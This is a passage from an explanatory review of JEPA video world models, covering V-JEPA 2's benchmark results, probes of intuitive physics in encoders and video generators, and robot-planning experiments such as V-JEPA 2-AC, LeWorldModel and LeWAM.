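| From 90,000 to 252,000 training steps | 0.8 |
| Higher resolution and longer clips | 0.7 |
| Total | 4.0 |

The final average was 88.2%. The training data included more than a million hours of video and a million photographs. Training on long, high-resolution clips from the start would have taken about 60 years on a single graphics processor. The researchers cut that time by a factor of about eight by using short, low-resolution clips for most of the run and switching to long, high-resolution ones at the end.

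V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2. The paper *V-JEPA 2* reports 69.7% for InternVideo2, the best rival video encoder in its comparison, and 55.4% for the best image encoder. The image encoders' weak results suggest that video teaches something about motion that photographs don't.

V-JEPA 2 was trained on more video than V-JEPA but did not clearly learn more about motion. Under the same test procedure, the 600-million-parameter V-JEPA scored 74.3% on Something-Something v2, and a V-JEPA 2 of the same size scored 74.0%. V-JEPA 2 averaged 1.2 points higher over the six tasks, but more than half of that gain came from ImageNet, whose photographs Meta had added to the training data.

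The training data also complicate the comparison with rivals. Much of the new video came from YouTube, and Meta's researchers selected scenes that resembled the training sets of Kinetics, Something-Something v2, COIN and Epic-Kitchens, four datasets they also used for testing. This selection improved average accuracy by 1.4 points over unselected YouTube video. They kept the test videos out of the pool, but the model had still trained on similar material. The researchers acknowledge that the encoders were trained on different data and so can be compared only as whole systems. The eight-point lead over InternVideo2 therefore doesn't show how much predicting representations helped.

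### Predicting what people will do next

Epic-Kitchens-100 tests foresight better than recognizing completed actions, which requires no prediction. It contains 100 hours of cooking filmed from the cook's point of view. The model must name an action one second before it starts, out of 3,568 possibilities. The score, recall-at-5, is the percentage of cases in which the right action is among the model's top five guesses, averaged over types of action.

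V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7, compared with 27.6 for the previous best system, PlausiVL, which is built on a language model and has eight billion weights. V-JEPA 2's predictor produced a representation of the scene one second ahead. A probe trained on labelled actions then guessed the action from that representation and the encoder's representation of the preceding video. At the same resolution, increasing the model's size from 300 million weights to a billion raised the score from 32.7 to 38.0. Accuracy fell when the model predicted further ahead.

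V-JEPA 2.1 scored 40.8 with two billion weights but 38.4 with one billion, which is lower than V-JEPA 2's score. Its new training method therefore did not improve anticipation by itself.

Epic-Kitchens tests knowledge of habits as well as physics. Someone standing at a sink with a sponge will probably wash something, and a model can learn that without understanding how water or sponges behave. Ego4D, another collection of first-person video, has a more physical task. A model must predict which object the person will touch next, where it is in the picture, what the person will do with it, and, to within a quarter of a second, when they will touch it.

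Mur-Labadia and colleagues report low overall scores for V-JEPA 2.1 (7.71 out of 100), V-JEPA 2 (6.02) and the best earlier system (5.67). The largest version of the image encoder DINOv3 scored 5.68. It was slightly better than V-JEPA 2.1 at locating and naming the next object (40.9 against 39.3), but much worse at locating it and predicting the time of contact (14.2 against 20.2). This pattern is consistent with the idea that training on video teaches a model how events unfold, although the two encoders also differ in size and training data.

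### Answering questions about videos

V-JEPA 2 can't answer questions by itself, so Meta's researchers attached it to a language model. A small network converts the output of V-JEPA 2's encoder into input the language model can use, and the combined system then trains on captions and question-answer pairs. The language model reads the question and writes the answer, and it can also use what it learned about the world from text.

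To measure the encoder's contribution, the researchers trained the same language model on the same 18 million examples with different frozen encoders. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for the best image encoder. V-JEPA 2's lead was larger on some tests that depend on the order of events. This is good evidence that an encoder can be useful to a language model without being trained on text itself, which many researchers had doubted.

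The headline results came from a different system, with another language model and 88.5 million training examples. It scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, which covers memory and physics among other skills, and 76.9% on TempCompass, which tests understanding of time. On Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a system must give opposite answers to the same question about two very similar clips and gets credit only if both are right, so random guessing between two answers would succeed 25% of the time. V-JEPA 2 scored 33.0% with the first language model and the smaller set of examples, and 44.5% in the new system at the same resolution. Since the encoder's size and original training were unchanged, most of that gain probably came from the extra examples and the new language model. These scores are better evidence of how well vision and language work together than of what a model learns from video alone.

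### IntPhys 2 and the problem of memory

V-JEPA's near-perfect score on IntPhys left little room for improvement, so Bordes and colleagues, most of them also at Meta, built a harder version. IntPhys 2 has 1,416 clips, each about ten seconds long, rendered with a video-game engine. They cover object permanence, continuity, solidity and whether objects keep their shape. The object always goes out of view at some point, sometimes because the camera turns away and back.

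Each scene has four clips, arranged so that the same movement is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight ahead when the path is clear, but not when a brick blocks it. A model therefore can't succeed by learning that certain movements look odd.

| Model | Main set (%) | Held-out set (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 |
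| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Cosmos | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Random guessing would score 50%. The main-set scores may overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for most of them and reported the best. The human scores are majority votes among three people, who judged clips one at a time.

Realistic scenery doesn't seem to be why the JEPA models scored poorly. On the easiest scenes, with plain surroundings and brightly coloured shapes, V-JEPA scored 52% and V-JEPA 2 scored 54%, both lower than on the hardest scenes. Keeping the camera still did not help either. Bordes and colleagues suggest memory as a major cause, since objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. This seems plausible, because a model that processes only a short window of video may no longer have access to the frames that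 showed the object. If so, the models may have learned that hidden objects persist but lose track of which objects were there, which would cause much the same practical problems for a robot working in a kitchen as not having learned it.

### Physics inside video generators

Bordes and colleagues published those scores in 2025. Two studies from June 2026 instead looked for physical knowledge by training probes on clips labelled possible or impossible. This method doesn't require a model to make predictions, so researchers can compare JEPAs directly with video generators.

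Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied three diffusion models that generate video. They ran the generation process backwards, from a real clip to noise, and recorded the network's internal activity along the way. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to judge whether the clip was physically possible. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the generator WAN-1.3B scored 81.3% and a 300-million-weight V-JEPA 2 scored 71.4%. All three generators beat both sizes of V-JEPA 2 tested.

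These figures are consistent with V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys because the tests differ. The probes classified single clips, which is harder than choosing between two, and they were trained on labelled examples, which the surprise test does not allow. The main comparison also averages over all of a network's layers, which lowers the score of a model that concentrates the information in a few of them. On IntPhys 2 the advantage disappeared. Every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%, and the generators and the other encoders were about level.

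Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) found less favourable results for generators in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* They compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE models with one generator, LTX-Video. Esmati and colleagues had also tested a smaller version of LTX-Video. One of the 2026 paper's benchmarks used yes-or-no questions adapted from MVP. The scores below are the percentage of pairs in which the probe classified both clips correctly.

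| Model | Linear probe (%) | Attentive probe (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 83.0 |

The linear probe gets one average over the whole clip, while the attentive probe can compare places and moments within it. The generator came first with the linear probe and last with the attentive one. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to, especially since nearly 60% of the pairs came from IntPhys and InfLevel, the benchmarks Esmati and colleagues used. Generators appear to store this information in a form that is easy to recover from an average, whereas V-JEPA's representations appear to contain more of it, spread over space and time.

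On IntPhys 2, VideoMAE, a pixel model, had the best result with an attentive probe, scoring 73.9% to V-JEPA 2's 66.0%. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips rank above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. The scores are noisy. The test had only 51 scenes, so the gap is about four scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score varied by 12 points between training runs. When Punzo and colleagues compared V-JEPA and VideoMAE models of equal size, most of the differences were not statistically significant, although V-JEPA had a significant lead on MVP.

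These results support the idea that a model can learn physical regularities from video, but they undermine the claim that it must predict representations to do so. LTX-Video also learns to generate clips from text descriptions, so its results don't isolate what it learned from video.

A probe can also find information that a model does not use. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer of a video generator at a time and checked how plausible the resulting videos were. In WAN-1.3B, adding noise to the early layers reduced plausibility the most, although the probes worked best on the middle layers. Generators of this kind also still produce videos that break the laws of physics, even though their internal activity distinguishes possible clips from impossible ones.

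## Can the models plan a robot's actions?

JEPAs can plan a robot's movements over a few seconds if someone gives them a picture of the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and moved objects in two labs that do not appear in its training data. Later JEPAs plan faster and further ahead, but nearly all of that progress is in simulation, and a change of colour can make them fail. In a real-robot test from October 2026, a JEPA did about as well as methods that copy human demonstrations, but it did so without planning.

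### How V-JEPA 2-AC chooses a movement

V-JEPA 2's predictions don't depend on what a robot is about to do, so Meta's researchers froze the encoder and trained a new "action-conditioned" predictor with 300 million weights. They used under 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The clips had no labels for the task or whether it succeeded, but they included seven numbers for each frame, giving the gripper's position, angle and opening. An action is the change in those numbers between one frame and the next, a quarter of a second later.

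The predictor takes the frames, gripper states and actions so far, and outputs the representation of the next frame. Training adds two losses. One is the average error of these predictions over the 15 steps of a four-second clip. The other makes the predictor feed its first prediction back in and predict a second step, as it must when it plans further ahead:

L = (1/15) Σ ‖ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁‖₁ + ‖P(a₁, a₂; s₁, z₁) − z₃‖₁

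Here zₖ is the representation of frame k and ẑₖ is the predicted representation. P is the predictor's final output after actions a₁ and a₂, starting from gripper state s₁. The double bars mean the sum of absolute differences.

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the code behind Meta's published results mistakenly compared the second prediction with z₂ instead of z₃. After they fixed this and retrained the model, its plans came much closer to the movements of a real arm in recorded videos. Meta's robot trials used the faulty version, so they may understate what the method can do.

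To plan, the system needs a photograph of the goal, such as the cup already in the gripper. It then works as follows:

1. Encode the current camera image and the goal image.
2. Draw several hundred candidate action sequences at random from a bell curve.
3. Predict the representation that each sequence would lead to.
4. Keep the sequences whose predictions are closest to the goal, and fit a new bell curve to them.
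5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then carry out the first action of the average sequence.
6. Take a new image and start again.

For a sequence of T actions, the distance to minimize is

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

The sum covers about 360,000 numbers, 1,408 for each of 256 image patches. Patches that show only background count as much as those that show the cup.

In the trials that Meta's researchers timed, T was 1, so the model looked just one movement ahead, at most about 13 cm, and chose the movement it predicted would bring the scene closest to the goal picture. It judged distance roughly. In one test the correct movement was 10 cm, but E was lowest at about 5 cm in the right direction. The robot can make up the difference because it looks again after every movement, and in simple reaching tests it ended within 4 cm of the goal.

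### The trials in two labs

*V-JEPA 2* compares V-JEPA 2-AC with two other models, Octo and Cosmos. Octo is a policy, a network that maps camera images directly to actions, and was trained to copy demonstrations. Cosmos is a video generator and used the same planning method as V-JEPA 2-AC. The researchers ran ten trials per task in each lab, but tested Cosmos only in the second. The figures are success rates in percent.

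| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a point | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 | 0 | 60 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Reach while holding a cup | 15 | 75 | – | – |
| Reach while holding a box | 70 | 75 | – | – |
| Pick and place a cup | 15 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pick and place a box | 10 | 65 | 0 | 50 |

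Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on all of Droid, while V-JEPA 2-AC used 23,000 recordings. V-JEPA 2-AC did better with far less robot data, which is good evidence that V-JEPA 2's video training helped. But Octo was not the strongest policy available for comparison, as Terver and colleagues credit the state of the art in handling objects to others, including Physical Intelligence's π series.

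The percentages are also rough. Picking up and placing a box includes grasping it, yet V-JEPA 2-AC completed the whole task in 13 of 20 trials but the grasp alone in only 5 of 20. Starting positions and other details of the setup probably affected the results a lot.

Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds on the same type of graphics processor, even though V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 800 candidates per round and Cosmos only 80. Both ran ten rounds, so Cosmos took 0.3 seconds per candidate and V-JEPA 2-AC took 0.002, a 150-fold difference. This supports LeCun's complaint that generating every detail is wasteful, although Cosmos is also a much bigger network, with seven billion weights. The comparison is weaker evidence about accuracy, because Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates to choose from.

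People also did part of the work. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model had no clear way to infer the directions in which the arm moves. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked. For pick-and-place tasks, they also gave the system two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system pursued the first for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four. In effect, people supplied the higher level of the hierarchy that LeCun proposed, leaving only the lower level to the model.

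Mur-Labadia and colleagues raised success at grasping a cup from 60% to 80% by using the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. That is two more successes in ten trials, which could easily be luck.

### Image encoders plan better than video encoders

Terver and colleagues, who include LeCun, trained predictors on several frozen encoders of the same size. Meta's image encoders, DINOv2 and DINOv3, led to clearly better plans than V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. The researchers attribute this to DINO separating objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few patches and the predictor can learn its motion more easily.

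This result fits poorly with LeCun's emphasis on video, but it doesn't weaken his case against predicting pixels, since DINO doesn't predict them either. The video encoders could make little use of motion in the test because they processed each frame separately, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. Terver and colleagues tried encoding several frames together and got much worse results. They did not test V-JEPA 2.1, which Meta designed to capture more local detail.

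Their best model for real-world data combined DINOv3 with a predictor trained to predict up to six steps ahead. On recordings of a real arm, it scored 48.2 for choosing movements close to the true ones, against 42.9 for the corrected V-JEPA 2-AC. On a simulated placing task, V-JEPA 2-AC scored 33.1% and their model 30.7%, a difference well within the noise. They also found that a model could accurately predict the results of a long series of actions and still plan badly.

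### LeWorldModel and the brittleness benchmark

*LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a small encoder and predictor together on recordings of the task, instead of using a pretrained encoder. It uses LeJEPA's SIGReg penalty to prevent collapse. PLDM, an earlier model of the same kind, needed a loss with seven terms.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., May 2026), again co-authored by LeCun, presents a benchmark for such models. In one task, Push-T, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of trials, DINO-WM (a predictor on frozen DINOv2) in 92%, and a policy that copies demonstrations in 75%. LeWorldModel did worst of the three when a simulated arm had to move a cube, succeeding in 72% of trials, compared with 86% for DINO-WM and 84% for the copying policy.

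The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a harder version of Push-T, on which LeWorldModel succeeded only about half the time even without any changes.

| Change | LeWorldModel (%) | PLDM (%) | DINO-WM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the background | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Size of the agent | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
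| Shape of the agent | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Shape of the block | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The background colour does not affect how to push a block, so it is the kind of detail that a JEPA is supposed to ignore. Predicting representations allows a model to drop irrelevant detail but does not ensure that it will. If the background is always the same in training, the loss does not train the encoder to ignore it.

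Broad pretraining seems to help. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) reports that models built on frozen DINO features handled changes in appearance much better than LeWorldModel. Every model failed when objects changed shape, because a new shape also changes what happens on contact.

The encoder can also discard information that planning needs. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), a LeWorldModel-style planner succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials on a task where the robot's actions changed only a small part of the picture. Success rose to about 35% with an extra loss that trained the model to infer each action from the representations before and after it, which encourages the encoder to keep information about the effects of actions.

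### Distant goals

In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, the roboticist animajumdar finds the case for predicting representations especially strong for long tasks. According to the essay, predicting every pixel seems plausible for the next 10 to 20 seconds, but much less so over minutes. In practice, JEPAs do worst on long tasks.

One reason is that prediction errors can grow exponentially with the number of predicted steps, as Terver and colleagues show. If each step multiplied the existing error by 1.1, the error would be 2.6 times as large after 10 steps and nearly 14,000 times as large after 100. The argument resembles LeCun's argument that language models cannot produce long, correct answers, and it has a similar weakness, since a robot that looks again after each movement can correct its course.

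*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested three ways of preventing collapse, including the slow-moving target encoder and SIGReg, on simulated tasks called Cup and Cliff. With goals forty steps away, planning failed in 38–52% of trials on Cup and 41–76% on Cliff, mostly because of irreversible errors. All three methods mixed tipped cups with upright ones in the representation space, so a planner that relies on distance could treat a spilled cup as close to the goal.

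Part of the trouble is the planner. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang point out that planners often score a sequence of actions by where it ends, although the robot carries out only the first part before planning again. When the two scored the point where the robot would stop instead, performance recovered on Push-T and on a navigation task. Intermediate goals also help. *WA-JEPA* (2026) improved results on distant goals by automatically retrieving suitable pictures from recorded demonstrations to use as intermediate goals.

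The biggest reported gain comes from adding a policy. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, a predictor and a policy together in a model of only 17 million weights. Like a diffusion model, the policy starts from random noise, so it can propose several different series of actions for the same goal. The predictor predicts where each series leads, and the policy continues from there. The planner then adjusts the actions to bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal and picks the best result.

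Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time and LeWorldModel 50.9%. On four tasks with goals 100 steps away, their success rates were 46.2% and 10.9%. LeWAM also produced 32 times as many plans per second, because it started from sensible proposals instead of random ones.

Much of this success comes from the policy. Without planning, the policy reached the goal in an average of 86.7% of trials across four tasks, and planning added 14.7 points on Push-T. On real robots, Fu and colleagues used the policy alone. LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, and a version with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder succeeded in 32. Diffusion Policy, an established method of copying demonstrations, succeeded in 35, and Physical Intelligence's π₀.₅ succeeded in 26. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

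Representing a scene as separate objects also looks promising for planning. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), whose model does this, reports success in 93 of 108 robot-arm planning trials, compared with 38 for V-JEPA 2.1. On the task where V-JEPA 2.1 did worst, it failed all 30 trials, while Slot-JEPA succeeded in 23.

### Robot policies built on video generators

Generative models can do better than the slow Cosmos planner. A world action model learns to generate future video and robot actions together, then outputs actions directly, without searching through hundreds of imagined futures. NVIDIA's DreamZero, for example, starts from a pretrained video generator and produces the video and the actions in the same process. Fast-WAM learns from generating video but skips that step when it controls the robot, so it avoids most of the computation that LeCun objects to.

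*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that generating video helps, because its experiments varied one design choice at a time. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and other conditions after training, adding video generation to a policy that copies demonstrations raised success from 78.0% to 81.2%. The benefit was largest when the camera moved. Policies with access to the generated future did about 15% better than matched policies without it. On familiar scenes, however, video generation made policies slightly worse.

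Tang and colleagues also tampered with the generated futures to see what information the policies relied on. Mixing in up to 50% noise changed the chosen actions by less than 1%. Reversing the order of the future frames cut success by 24–32% on the altered scenes. The policies therefore depended on the order of events and very little on the exact image. That fits LeCun's view that most visual detail doesn't matter for action, even though the result comes from the approach he rejects.

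Tang and colleagues also compared eight kinds of representation. Those that combine several frames, including V-JEPA's and a video generator's, did better on familiar scenes, while those that treat each frame separately, including DINOv3's, did better on altered ones. This division does not match the one between JEPAs and generators. The study has its own limits, since the models were of moderate size and the real-robot part compared predicted actions with recorded ones without moving a robot. They also cite an earlier comparison in which world action models coped well with noise and lighting changes but poorly with changes in geometry, and responded more slowly than policies that do not model video.

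### Does prediction make representations useful for action?

*What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe could infer a robot's action from an encoder's output. Its subtitle, "Prediction over Reconstruction", suggests that the results support LeCun's thesis, and the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites the study as evidence that predicting representations works better than reconstructing pixels.

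The results are less clear. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.86 after extra training on robot actions, and the pixel-trained VideoMAE scored 0.83. With both encoders frozen, VideoMAE scored 0.51 and V-JEPA 2 scored 0.46. Most of the models that did badly were trained on still images, including two that compress and reconstruct pictures, which scored below zero. Training on video therefore seems to help, whichever target the model predicts. Yeom and colleagues caution that the encoders differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

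In the study's best-controlled test, shuffling the recorded actions so that they no longer matched the video lowered V-JEPA 2's score after the extra training from 0.86 to 0.18. Training on video gave the encoder a useful start, but the extra training brought its full benefit only when the actions matched the video.

The weak scores for image encoders seem to conflict with DINO's success in planning, possibly because Yeom and colleagues averaged the representation over the whole image, which discards much of the information about where things are, while Terver and colleagues kept every patch. A good probe score also did not guarantee good control. When Yeom and colleagues trained a robot policy on two of the learned representations, neither clearly improved overall success under changed conditions.

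### LeCun after Meta

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. The published robot results reveal little about what the company is building, since V-JEPA 2.1 came from Meta and the brittleness benchmark lists LeCun under New York University. TechCrunch reported on secrecy in the field in September 2026, so AMI Labs' private work may be ahead of these papers. Outsiders cannot yet count that work as evidence for his thesis.
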